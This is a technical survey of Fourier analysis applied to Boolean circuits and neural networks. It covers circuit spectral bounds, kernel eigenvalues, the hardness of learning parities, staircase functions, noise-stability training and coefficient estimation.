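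2. Rewrite each short tree as an AND of small ORs. These ANDs merge with the AND gates in the next layer, so the circuit loses a layer. Repeat until only a short decision tree is left. A tree that reads at most k inputs has degree at most k.
3. Compare this with the original spectrum. Fixing inputs moves the weight on a set S, on average, to the part of S that is still free. If the original function had much weight on large sets, the restricted function would often have a high degree, but it almost never does.

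*Tight Bounds on the Fourier Spectrum of AC0* (Tal, 2017) improved the bound by showing that a circuit of depth d with m gates has Fourier weight at most 2^(−Ω(k/log^(d−1) m)) at degree k or above, where Ω hides a constant factor. Keeping only the terms up to a degree of order log^(d−1)(m) · log(1/ε) therefore approximates the circuit with mean squared error ε, as *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (2026) also derives.

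These results concern large circuits. For a two-layer circuit of 1,000 gates, the explicit bound above falls below 1 only when t exceeds about 48,000, so it gives no information about a network with twenty inputs.

The theorem also doesn't apply to threshold neurons, which can do more than AND and OR gates. An AND/OR circuit of depth d and size S has total influence of at most (O(log S))^(d−1). *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (2015) credits this bound to Boppana, who sharpened an earlier result of Linial, Mansour and Nisan. A single threshold neuron can compute majority on n inputs, but majority has total influence of about 0.8√n, so AND/OR circuits of fixed depth need exponentially many gates to compute it.

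*An average-case depth hierarchy theorem* proves that low total influence does not guarantee a small circuit either, even if the circuit only has to approximate the function.

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) warns that the theorem doesn't automatically carry over to non-uniform training data. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) extends Tal's bound to the biased Fourier basis for independent inputs that are each true with the same probability p.

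### The sum of absolute coefficients

For threshold neurons, a more useful quantity is the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients,

L = Σ |f̂(S)|.

Bruck, working with Smolensky and with Siu around 1990, linked this sum to the size of threshold circuits. A small L guarantees a small network with one hidden layer. Suppose we draw m sets at random, choosing each set S with probability |f̂(S)|/L, and count each drawn parity's value on row x, times the sign of its coefficient, as one vote. The expected vote is f(x)/L, which has the correct sign. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of the votes is wrong on a given row with probability at most e^(−m/(2L²)). If m is more than about 1.4nL², these probabilities add up to less than 1 over all 2ⁿ rows, so some choice of m parities gives the correct answer everywhere. Each parity takes at most n threshold neurons, and the output neuron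 can add up the votes, so the hidden layer needs about 1.4n²L² neurons.

L, the sum of the absolute values of the Fourier coefficients, is 1 for parity. For AND on n inputs it is 3 − 2^(2−n), which stays below 3 even though every coefficient is nonzero. But a large L doesn't imply a large network. For majority on 3, 5, 7 and 9 inputs, L is 2, 3.5, 6 and about 10.4, and it keeps growing exponentially, yet a single neuron can compute majority on any number of inputs.

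Bruck also proved a lower bound on the number of parities needed, which depends on the largest Fourier coefficient. Suppose f is the sign of p, a weighted sum of s parities, and let w be the largest absolute weight in p. By Plancherel's identity, the average of |p| is the sum of each weight times the matching coefficient of f, so it is at most s · w · max|f̂(S)|. It is also at least w, because the average of p times any parity is that parity's weight. So s is at least 1/max|f̂(S)|. A neuron whose inputs are parities instead of single bits therefore needs at least 32 of them to compute the inner product of ten bits, and at least 2^(n/2) for n bits. A flat spectrum rules out small networks of this form, even though nine ordinary gates can compute the ten-bit inner product.

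### Comparing the measures

Another candidate is the spectral entropy, Σ f̂(S)² log₂(1/f̂(S)²), which measures how widely the weight is spread. It is 0 when one set holds all the weight and n when all 2ⁿ sets hold equal shares. The table compares five measures on functions of ten bits. The values follow from the definitions, and the last row gives typical values for a function whose truth table is generated by coin tosses.

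| Function | Two-input gates | Degree | Total influence | Coefficients above 0.1 in size | L | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 9 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 9 | 10 | 0.02 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.08 |
| Inner product | 9 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 32 | 10 |
| Random | over 60 | 10 | 5 | about 1 | 25.5 | 8.9 |

None of these measures tracks the number of gates. All four functions have the same degree. Parity is the most complex of the four by total influence but the simplest by L and entropy. The inner product has a larger L and a higher entropy than a random function, although it needs less than a sixth as many gates.

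Mansour proved in 1992 that an OR of s ANDs has nearly all its Fourier weight on relatively few coefficients, s^(O(log log s)) for a fixed accuracy. The converse is false, because the parity of n bits has only one nonzero coefficient but needs an OR of 2^(n−1) ANDs.

Each measure can therefore support a conclusion about a particular kind of circuit. High total influence rules out small AND/OR circuits of fixed depth, and a small L guarantees that a threshold network of modest size can compute the function. Knowing only that a spectrum "looks simple" isn't enough to conclude much about the network.

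### Tests on trained networks

Trained networks might still follow one of these measures in practice. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) trained small recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into each other, to compute Boolean functions. They used both degree and total influence as proxies for a function's complexity, because the AND and XOR of n bits have the same degree but AND is much easier to compute.

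In one experiment, 10,000 randomly connected networks were trained on two samples of 2,000 five-bit functions. The first sample was uniformly random, and the second was chosen to match the joint distribution of degree and total influence over all five-bit functions. The networks performed almost equally well on both.

This is weak evidence about whether the two measures predict difficulty. A uniform sample already follows that joint distribution, apart from chance variation, so the samples should give similar results either way. Degree also varies little here, since about 86% of five-bit functions have degree 5. Testing the measures would require comparing performance on functions with low and high values of each, and Talpir and Schneidman do not report this comparison. They did find that networks with the same number of connections differed widely in how many functions they could learn,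 depending on their wiring, and that short loops of two or three neurons helped.

*Learning complexity of many-body quantum sign structures* (Schurov, Kravchenko and colleagues, 2025) provides a more informative test, using models of magnets with up to 24 spins, each pointing up or down. The lowest-energy quantum state assigns a real number to every arrangement of spins, and the signs of these numbers form a Boolean function. Neural networks have trouble learning this function when the magnet is frustrated, meaning its interactions favor conflicting arrangements.

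Schurov and colleagues computed the exact spectra for square, triangular and kagome lattices (the last is a pattern of triangles and hexagons) and measured their complexity in three ways:

- The participation ratio, (Σf̂(S)²)²/Σf̂(S)⁴, is an effective number of terms. It equals 1 for a single parity.
- The weight complexity is the number of terms, taken from the largest down, that together hold a given share of the weight. They used 20%.
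- The reconstruction complexity is the number of terms needed to get the sign right on a given share of the arrangements. They used 80%.

All three measures rose sharply in the frustrated regions, where earlier work found that networks perform poorly. Without frustration, the signs follow a single parity over half the spins, and a simple network learns them easily.

But the measures didn't fully explain how hard the signs were to learn. At one setting, the kagome lattice scored the same as the triangular lattice at its most complex, yet its signs were much harder for networks to learn. Schurov and colleagues then kept only the largest terms of a spectrum and trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on the signs of the shortened sum. On the triangular lattice, accuracy fell as they added terms, up to about 100, and then rose. When they gave all the retained terms equal coefficients, the square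 lattice was much easier to learn with 400 terms than with 100.

They suggest that the arrangement of the parities on the lattice matters, because some parities reinforce each other and others conflict. The signs of the coefficients also mattered. When all coefficients had the same size, networks learned better with the original signs than with every sign positive.

However, one of their reasons for expecting short spectra to be easy is mistaken. They state that functions with short Fourier expansions also have short expressions as ORs of ANDs, but parity is a counterexample. Their experiments also measure how well a network of fixed size learns from a small sample of arrangements, not how small a network could be.

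### The function and the mechanism

A more basic objection is that, as the two XOR networks showed, an output spectrum describes a function, not the mechanism that computes it.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) give an example in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They trained networks on formulas like "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₃ or x₄)" but with eight pairs. The hidden neurons learned to detect pairs in which both inputs were false, rather than to compute the ORs as expected, and the output was false if any neuron detected such a pair. The two descriptions are logically equivalent by De Morgan's laws, so they have the same truth table and the same spectrum, and finding out which one a network uses requires looking inside it.

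One reply is that hidden neurons also have spectra, which would differ between a neuron that detects two true inputs and one that detects two false inputs.

A single neuron's spectrum can still fail to show the neuron's role. Suppose a ReLU neuron has equal positive weights on eight inputs and helps to detect four particular pairs of them. By symmetry, all 28 pairs of those inputs have the same coefficient, so its spectrum does not distinguish those four pairs from the other 24. Identifying them requires looking at the pattern across neurons.

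### Reading codes from the signs of weights

Adler and colleagues read this pattern from the weights, without computing any spectrum. They call their theory feature channel coding. A feature is something a layer detects, such as "x₃ and x₁₁ are both true", and its code is the set of neurons that detect it. In this example, x₃ and x₁₁ have positive weights on all of these neurons. With 0 for false and 1 for true, each neuron in the code computes approximately ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b). If b is large enough and the neuron's other inputs are false, this is positive only when x₃ and x₁₁ are both true.

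Their main example is a network with sixteen inputs, sixteen hidden ReLU neurons and one output. They trained it on an OR of eight ANDs, with each input in exactly one AND. The raw weights looked disordered. But when they put the columns for inputs that share an AND side by side and kept only the neurons with positive output weights, the two columns in each pair were almost identical. For example, x₃ and x₁₁ both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15.

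Codes can overlap without causing many errors. Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four pairs, so it also responds when x₃ and x₄ are true, although they are not a pair. But the actual pair, x₃ and x₁₁, shares six neurons, so it produces a much stronger signal than x₃ and x₄, which share only neurons 0 and 4.

Neurons with negative output weights help suppress the false signals. Their weights on paired inputs tend to have opposite signs, so a neuron responds when one input is true and its partner is false. Adler and colleagues describe these neurons as essentially computing XOR. A single ReLU neuron cannot compute XOR, but one neuron can detect "x₃ and not x₁₁" and another can detect "x₁₁ and not x₃".

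These codes are connected to Fourier coefficients because a ReLU neuron's coefficient for a pair of inputs is non-negative when their weights have the same sign and non-positive when the signs are opposite. For two inputs from the same AND, the output gives positive weights to neurons where the signs match and negative weights to neurons where they differ, so both kinds of neuron push the output's pair coefficient in the same direction. For inputs from different ANDs, the contributions have mixed signs and partly cancel. The weight signs therefore give some of the information in the hidden spectra, and they can still be read with 128 inputs, when the truth table is far too large to list.

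To recover the formula, Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matched each input with the one whose column was most strongly correlated with its own. When the network had enough training data to generalize well, this identified nearly all the pairs. However, the method assumes that the formula consists of disjoint pairs. Because it also discards the signs of the weights, its success doesn't show that the signs alone carry the formula.

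They also used codes to explain when networks fail. They trained networks with 32 inputs on ORs of four-input ANDs. For each AND, they counted the neurons that had a positive output weight and positive weights on all four of the AND's inputs. About half the neurons had positive output weights, and about half of those neurons' input weights were positive. With j hidden neurons and k ANDs, each AND can therefore have about 32j/(16k) such neurons. For j = k = 32 this is 2, almost exactly what they observed, whereas random signs would give about 1.

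Errors began to accumulate when the average fell below a threshold between 1.5 and 2, which happened when there were about as many ANDs as hidden neurons. This supports the theory, but a correlation between missing codes and errors doesn't prove that the missing codes cause the errors.

In a further test, a network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons learned to detect four consecutive 1s. Every input string had its 1s close together. Adler and colleagues extracted a code of about 13 neurons, on average, for each possible position of the run. They then built a classifier that reported a run of four if all the neurons in the code for its position were active enough. The table gives averages over 50 training runs.

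| | Network | Codes alone |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| False negatives | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Exact positions of all runs correct | not part of its task | 82.6% |

The codes capture most of what the network does. They also locate the runs, although the task never required the network to output their locations. But the classifier makes about six times as many errors as the network, perhaps partly because it ignores the neurons with negative output weights.

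Deeper networks are still hard to analyze. If a known linear map scrambles the inputs before the first layer, multiplying the first-layer weights by that map makes the codes visible again. But from the second layer on, an analyst must first work out which features the previous layer's neurons represent after the ReLU. Adler and colleagues outline a layer-by-layer procedure for this but have no reliable way to carry it out.

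## Which Fourier terms do networks learn easily?

A network may be able to compute a function and still fail to learn it from examples. One hidden layer of 51 ReLU neurons can compute the parity of 50 bits, but standard training methods fail to find suitable weights. How easily a network learns a Fourier term depends mostly on the term's degree and on whether the target also contains lower-degree terms that lead up to it. Networks are often biased toward low-degree terms even before training.

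### Random networks before training

Training starts from random weights, so before training, the network computes a random function. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, study this function in the limit of very wide layers, where the outputs on any collection of inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The network's kernel K(x, y), which is the covariance of the outputs on x and y over random draws of the weights, therefore describes the random function completely.

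We can compute the kernel one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron's totals on x and y have the same variance and correlation c. The next layer applies the activation function to both totals and adds up many such results, so the new correlation depends only on c. For a ReLU network without biases, with its weights scaled to keep the variance constant, the rule is

r(c) = (√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c))/π.

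For ±1 inputs, the correlation before the first hidden layer is the average of xᵢyᵢ, which is the fraction of matching bits minus the fraction of differing bits. Each hidden layer then applies r once. If two inputs differ in half their bits, their correlation starts at c = 0 and rises to 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two. It keeps rising toward 1 with each layer, so a very deep random ReLU network of this kind gives almost the same output on every input.

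### Why the kernel is diagonal in the parity basis

K(x, y) depends only on how many bits of x and y match, so it is a function of the products zᵢ = xᵢyᵢ. Like any function of ±1 variables, it has a Fourier expansion. It treats the zᵢ alike, so its coefficient on a set depends only on the set's size. Write μₖ for the coefficient on sets of k inputs. The parity of z over S is χ_S(x)χ_S(y), which gives

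K(x, y) = Σ μ_|S| χ_S(x) χ_S(y), with the sum running over all sets S.

Multiplying both sides by χ_T(y) and averaging over y removes every term except the one for T, which leaves μ_|T| χ_T(x). Applying the kernel to a parity therefore only multiplies it by a number, so the parities are the kernel's eigenfunctions and the μₖ are its eigenvalues. Yang and Salman prove this for fully connected networks of any depth.

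A random network's Fourier coefficient on S has mean zero and variance μ_|S|, so the eigenvalue μₖ is the average spectral weight that random networks have on each set of k inputs.

Let Φ(c) be the kernel as a function of the starting correlation c. The formula for a coefficient gives

μₖ = the average over z of z₁z₂…zₖ · Φ((z₁ + … + zₙ)/n).

With three inputs, the starting correlation is 1, ⅓, −⅓ or −1, and the formula becomes

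μ₀ = [Φ(1) + 3Φ(⅓) + 3Φ(−⅓) + Φ(−1)]/8

μ₁ = [Φ(1) + Φ(⅓) − Φ(−⅓) − Φ(−1)]/8

μ₂ = [Φ(1) − Φ(⅓) − Φ(−⅓) + Φ(−1)]/8

μ₃ = [Φ(1) − 3Φ(⅓) + 3Φ(−⅓) − Φ(−1)]/8.

Each input in the set contributes a difference and each input outside it contributes a sum, as in the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform. The eigenvalue μ₃ is a third difference of Φ, so it is small when Φ is smooth.

The next table gives the share of the expected spectral weight at each degree for ReLU networks without biases. The figures are original calculations from these formulas, not published results.

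| Hidden layers | Constant | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 50.0% | 12.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.2% | 11.2% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 85.5% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 1.1% |

A network with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases has no Fourier weight at degree 3 because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The first part is linear in the inputs, and the second doesn't change when all inputs are negated, so it has only even-degree terms. The network therefore can't compute x₁x₂x₃, even after training.

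More layers make degree-3 terms possible, but they also increase the constant's share. The degree-2 share peaks at one layer and the degree-3 share at four. Yang and Salman also found, with 128 inputs, that the best depth for a degree increased with the degree. When they trained ReLU networks on polynomials, the depth with the lowest error also increased with the polynomial's degree, and adding layers beyond that depth increased the error.

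### The preference for simple functions is not universal

Earlier work proposed that random networks favor simple functions and that this helps explain why trained networks generalize. Yang and Salman tested how general this preference is by drawing 10,000 random networks with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and recording the sign of each network's output on every input.

With ReLU neurons, one of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions made up more than 10% of the sample. The kernel explains this, because the constant term had more than 80% of the expected weight. With erf, an S-shaped activation function, repeated functions became rarer as the variance of the weights increased, and at a variance of 4 no function appeared twice.

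Depth can remove the preference. In a 32-layer erf network with a weight variance of 4 and no biases, all the odd-degree eigenvalues were equal and the even-degree ones were zero. The signs of such a network's outputs form a uniformly random odd function (one whose output flips when all its inputs flip), so the network is as likely to compute the parity of seven bits as to copy one bit.

Yang and Salman prove that a weaker preference holds for every network of this kind, with μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …. However, these inequalities allow all the eigenvalues in a chain to be equal, as in the erf example. They also compare single sets, so the total weight at a higher degree can still be larger because there are more sets of that size.

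### From eigenvalues to learning speed

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights slightly to reduce a loss, such as the mean squared error. In a sufficiently wide network, each weight barely moves, and the output changes as it would in a linear model with fixed features. If only the last layer is trained, K governs how the output changes. If all layers are trained, a related kernel, the neural tangent kernel, does, and parities are its eigenfunctions too.

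With squared error, each step multiplies the remaining error in the coefficient on S by 1 − 2αμ_|S|, where α is the learning rate. The network therefore learns each parity independently, at a speed set by that parity's eigenvalue. When n is large, μₖ is roughly a constant divided by nᵏ, where the constant depends on k, the activation function and the depth. Ignoring those constants, a parity of three inputs out of 100 takes about 10,000 times as many steps to learn as a single input.

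The neural tangent kernel usually has more of its weight at high degrees than K does. In line with this, training all layers worked better in Yang and Salman's experiments, except when the target was constant. They also used a degree's share of the weight to predict the final error, but call it only a rough indicator.

The linear description fails for small networks that learn new features. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model with fixed features needs on the order of nᵏ of them to represent every parity of k of the n inputs with weights of moderate size. In the paper's experiments, networks with as few as ten hidden neurons learned such parities, which required changing their features.

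### Why a hidden parity gives almost no gradient

Suppose the target is χ_S, the parity of an unknown set S of k inputs out of n. Let g(x) be the derivative of the network's output with respect to one of its weights. With squared error, the gradient for this weight is −2 times the average of (χ_S(x) − f(x))g(x), where f is the network's current function. Only the term −2ĝ(S) depends on the target.

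There are C(n, k) sets of k inputs, so by Parseval's identity, the average of ĝ(S)² over the possible targets is at most 1/C(n, k) times the average of g². With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 sets, so the signal is typically at most 1/140 of g's typical size. With n = 100 and k = 10, the bound is about one part in four million.

Training estimates this average from m random examples, with an error of around 1/√m times g's typical size. Detecting the signal in one weight therefore takes about as many examples as there are possible sets.

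The examples contain enough information to find S. If the labels have no errors, Gaussian elimination can find it from slightly more than n examples, because each example gives an exact linear equation. But gradient descent uses only averages over examples, and those averages barely depend on S.

Barak and colleagues identify the small signal that remains. Take a ReLU neuron with every weight equal to 1 and no bias, and let the loss be minus the average of target times output. The gradient on weight i is then minus the average of

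χ_S(x) · xᵢ · [1 if x₁ + … + xₙ is positive, otherwise 0].

The expression in brackets is half the majority function plus a constant. If i is in S, multiplying χ_S by xᵢ removes that input from the parity, so the gradient is half of a majority coefficient of degree k − 1. If i is outside S, multiplying adds the input, so the degree is k + 1. Majority has smaller coefficients at higher degrees, so the weights on inputs in S have larger gradients than the others.

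With 101 inputs and k = 2, the gradients have size 0.04 for the two relevant weights and 0.0004 for the others, so the relevant inputs are easy to spot. With k = 4, the sizes fall to 0.0004 and 0.00001, respectively. The ratio is still large, but measuring gradients this small takes millions of examples. The number of examples needed grows roughly as n^(k−1). This neuron gives no signal when k is odd, because majority has no terms of even degree. A nonzero bias can remove that obstacle.

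### Hidden progress on sparse parities

Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with fresh random examples at every step. They tested fifteen configurations, including two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons, single neurons with zigzag or sine activation functions, and networks that multiply k weighted sums together. They varied the loss, the distribution of initial weights and the number of examples per step, from 1 to 1,024.

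Every combination reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs, using the best of four learning rates. Transformers and two-layer networks with only k hidden neurons also succeeded, but needed at least 16 examples per step.

In most configurations, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then suddenly fell. Several results contradict the explanation that training is a random search that eventually succeeds by chance. Such a search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs finished much sooner than usual. The time depended mainly on the initial weights, not on which examples the network received. If the search were random, wider networks would also find the answer faster by searching in more places at once, but beyond a certain width they were no faster.

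The hidden progress can be seen in a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over a separate block of inputs containing one relevant input. If the loss is minus the average of target times output, the gradient on an irrelevant input's weight averages to zero, and a relevant input's weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks.

With k = 3 and every weight starting at 1, each relevant weight w satisfies dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t). The next table shows three blocks of 100 inputs each. The errors were calculated for this report by treating the sum over the irrelevant inputs as normally distributed.

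| Time | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 48.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.1% |

The relevant weight quadruples in the first three quarters of the time, but the error hardly changes because the 99 irrelevant inputs in each block together still outweigh the relevant one. Barak and colleagues prove that when k is at least 3, the share of the time spent at 49% error or above approaches 1 as the blocks grow. In ordinary networks, they found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose steadily while the loss stayed flat.

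These results cover small parities, and on larger problems the number of steps grew faster with n than expected from the small cases. The proof for ordinary two-layer networks requires an even k, specially chosen initial weights and about nᵏ examples per step, so it doesn't explain why training worked with one example at a time.

### Staircase functions

A network can learn x₁x₂x₃ much more easily if the target also contains x₁ and x₁x₂. The reason lies in how a neuron φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b) learns when its weights start near zero. The training signal for wᵢ is proportional to the average of f(x) · xᵢ · φ′(total), where f is the target, φ′ is the slope of the activation function, and total is the input to φ.

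At the start, the slope is nearly the same for every input, so the signal on wᵢ is proportional to f̂({i}). If f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, only w₁ has a nonzero signal. Once w₁ has grown, the slope has the form p + qx₁, so the signal on w₂ is p·f̂({2}) + q·f̂({1, 2}) = q, and w₂ grows next. The slope can then acquire a term in x₁x₂, which gives w₃ a signal through f̂({1, 2, 3}). The early terms drop out of the error as the network fits them, but the later terms remain.

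If the target is only x₁x₂x₃, all three signals start near zero. With 100 inputs, training must in effect pick out one of 161,700 possible triples. For the staircase, it has to find three inputs one at a time, each from about 100 candidates.

The merged-staircase property generalizes this example. A function has it if we can order the function's nonzero Fourier terms so that each contains at most one input that hasn't appeared in an earlier term. Majority has the property. So does the selection function "if x₁ then x₂ else x₃", because x₂ and x₃ have linear terms and x₁x₂ then adds only x₁. XOR doesn't, because its only term introduces two inputs.

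Leap complexity measures how far a function is from this ideal. It is the largest number of new inputs that any one term introduces when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 1 for a staircase, 2 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, and k for a single parity of k inputs.

*The merged-staircase property* (2022) studies very wide two-layer networks and targets that depend on a small, fixed number of the n inputs. It proves that the property is necessary for learning with a number of examples proportional to n, and sufficient except for special values of the coefficients. Some symmetric functions have the property but cannot be learned in this way.

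Leap complexity also depends on the distribution of the inputs. When inputs are rarely true, XOR has large linear terms, which provide a training signal for each input separately. A network that learns XOR from such data may still fail to learn it among many uniformly random inputs.

With more layers, a network can reuse whole groups of inputs. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study targets in which each large parity is the product of a few smaller parities from the same target. With eight inputs, an example has three levels of terms:

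- x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆ and x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

Each level has the same total spectral weight. A network can learn the pairs in its first layer, multiply them to form the groups of four in the next, and then multiply those. It tests only products of terms it has already found, so it doesn't search all large sets. Ren and colleagues prove that a network whose depth grows as the logarithm of n can learn such targets efficiently. Their method trains one layer at a time, unlike ordinary training.

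They also prove that networks with a fixed number of layers cannot even approximate these targets if their activation functions are smooth and their weight matrices are limited in size. These conditions exclude networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which can compute any parity exactly and, with more neurons, a sum of parities. The result therefore separates deep networks only from shallow networks with moderate weights.

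### Is one particular parity hard to learn?

The earlier argument about small gradients relies on averaging over all sets of k inputs. It doesn't apply to the parity of all n inputs, because there is only one set of that size. But in practice, this parity is no easier to learn than the other parities.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that training fails on any particular parity of enough inputs, including the full one. Their main result applies to the following setting:

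- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.
- The loss is minus the average of target times output, over all 2ⁿ inputs.
- The weights start as independent Gaussian values.
- Each step follows the exact gradient and adds fresh Gaussian noise to every weight.

After training, the average of the target times the output has absolute value at most e^(−k/18) with probability close to 1, unless the number of steps or another parameter is exponentially large in k. The average would be 1 if the network had learned the parity.

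In the proof, the gradients depend on Fourier coefficients of threshold functions such as "1 if w · x > 0, otherwise 0". The squared coefficient on S, averaged over Gaussian weights w, is an eigenvalue of the kernel for random threshold neurons. Shoshani and Shamir show that this average is less than 6e^(−k/4). Majority, with its equal weights, is a rare exception whose coefficients shrink much more slowly. Since the gradient is tiny for almost all weights, the added noise dominates, and the network's weights move randomly without reaching exceptions like majority.

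The constants in the theorem are so large that, for a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, trained for 1,000 steps with noise of standard deviation 0.01, it applies only to parities of about 945 inputs or more. The theorem proves that the difficulty grows exponentially with k, but the failures at smaller sizes are known from experiments. It also doesn't conflict with the successes of Barak and colleagues, whose parities had at most four inputs.

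No such result can hold for every network, because a method can start with the answer. Less trivially, earlier work showed that a network with a specially designed structure and initial weights can learn any parity by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from random examples. In effect, training makes the network carry out Gaussian elimination. Another network, with a bump-shaped activation function and integer initial weights, can achieve a small but useful correlation with a parity.

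For the squared error, Shoshani and Shamir's proof covers only a single ReLU neuron. Such a neuron can't compute a parity, but for even k of at least 4, suitable weights reduce the error from 1 to at most 1 − 1/(8k²). Training fails to find even this improvement. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for a very broad class of networks, but the question is open both for the squared error with a full hidden layer and for ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

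### Inputs that never vary in training

A preference for low degrees also affects what a network does on inputs unlike its training data. If one input never changes during training, many functions fit the data equally well. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, give the example

f(x) = ½x₂x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₂x₃ − ½x₁x₃x₄,

which is the XOR of x₂ and x₃ when x₁ is false and the XOR of x₃ and x₄ when x₁ is true. Suppose that x₂ is always false in training, so it always equals +1. The lowest-degree function that fits the data leaves x₂ out of every term:

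½x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₃ − ½x₁x₃x₄.

When x₂ varies again, this function is wrong on the quarter of rows where x₁ is false and x₂ is true. Half its mean squared error is ½, which equals the influence of x₂ on f. The same equality holds for any Boolean function and any frozen input if the network learns the lowest-degree fit.

Abbe and colleagues proved this prediction only for linear models, but they found that fully connected networks and transformers came close to it on several targets. A term missing from a trained network's spectrum may therefore reflect gaps in the training data rather than the function that generated the labels.

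Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, ask whether a low-degree preference also leads a network to represent the hidden variables behind its data. They assume that training minimizes the sum of the degrees of the network's successive steps. With a single task, recovering the hidden variables first never gives a lower sum than solving the task directly. With many tasks, one shared representation can make each task simpler, and the preference then favors it. But the assumption is strong, since the kernel results show that the preference depends on the architecture.

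### Encouraging stable functions

Training can also push a network toward low-degree functions directly, by rewarding noise stability. This quantity combines all the Fourier coefficients, and we can estimate it by comparing outputs on pairs of inputs. Penalizing each high-degree coefficient separately would be impractical with many input variables. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) uses noise stability to measure and train transformers.

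If a function's spectral weights sum to 1 and its noise stability at ρ is 1 − δ, then its total weight at degree T and above is at most δ/(1 − ρᵀ), because noise multiplies each of those weights by ρᵀ or less. Haris and colleagues print this bound with the wrong sign on a logarithm, which would make the bound hold for every degree.

Total influence and noise stability each give an upper bound on the Fourier weight at high degrees, around 15 and above, for language models reading 256 tokens. For RoBERTa, the bound was 0.19 based on total influence and 0.02 based on noise stability. For GPT-2, the bounds were 0.003 and 0.0005. The actual weights may be lower. Because tokens are not bits, these figures refer to a generalization of the Fourier spectrum.

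To encourage stability during training, Haris and colleagues make a noisy copy Y of each input X. Each token stays the same with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and is otherwise replaced by a random one. They run the network on both inputs, multiply the two probabilities it gives to each possible answer, and add up the products. They subtract γ times this sum from the loss, where γ is a constant. For a Boolean output, the average value of the sum is (1 + stability)/2.

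In the tests on sparse parities, ρ and γ were both 0.05. Under the convention for noise stability used here, the correlation between X and Y is then 0.525. A parity of k bits has stability 0.525ᵏ, which is 0.28 for two bits, 0.14 for three and about 0.000003 for twenty. The method may help with parities because a three-bit parity, though less stable than a constant, is far more stable than functions that depend on many inputs at once. The reward is also small enough that a network gains little by outputting a constant.

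Training was about 35% faster when two or three of 10 to 100 bits were relevant and some labels were incorrect. On addition modulo 113, the number of steps fell by 27%, from about 4,500 to about 3,300. Haris and colleagues call this a 36% acceleration, which is correct as the increase in speed. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, the network needed about 75% fewer steps to reach high accuracy at predicting the next token.

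The method takes fewer steps, but it runs the network an additional time at each one, which adds about a third to the computation per step if computing gradients takes twice as long as running the network. This would nearly cancel the benefit of fewer steps for modular addition, while the gain on WikiText-2 would remain substantial. The compared runs also used the same random seed. Since the time to learn a parity depends heavily on the initial weights, the smaller gains need testing over many seeds.

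## How are the important coefficients found in a trained network?

The truth table of a network with 100 inputs is far too long to list, but an analyst can still run the network on any chosen input. Such runs are enough to estimate any single coefficient and, with a suitable search, to find the large ones among 2¹⁰⁰ candidates.

### Estimating one coefficient

The coefficient on S is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs, so we can estimate it by averaging this product over a random sample. For a Boolean function each product is ±1, so by Hoeffding's inequality the average of m products is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). To keep this probability to at most 1% with ε = 0.05, it is enough to take m = 2·ln(200)/0.05², or about 4,240 samples. This sample size does not depend on the number of inputs, but halving ε quadruples it.

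*A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) states that the number of samples grows in the same way for any function with absolute value at most 1. For a logit with absolute value up to B, reaching the same error takes B² times as many samples.

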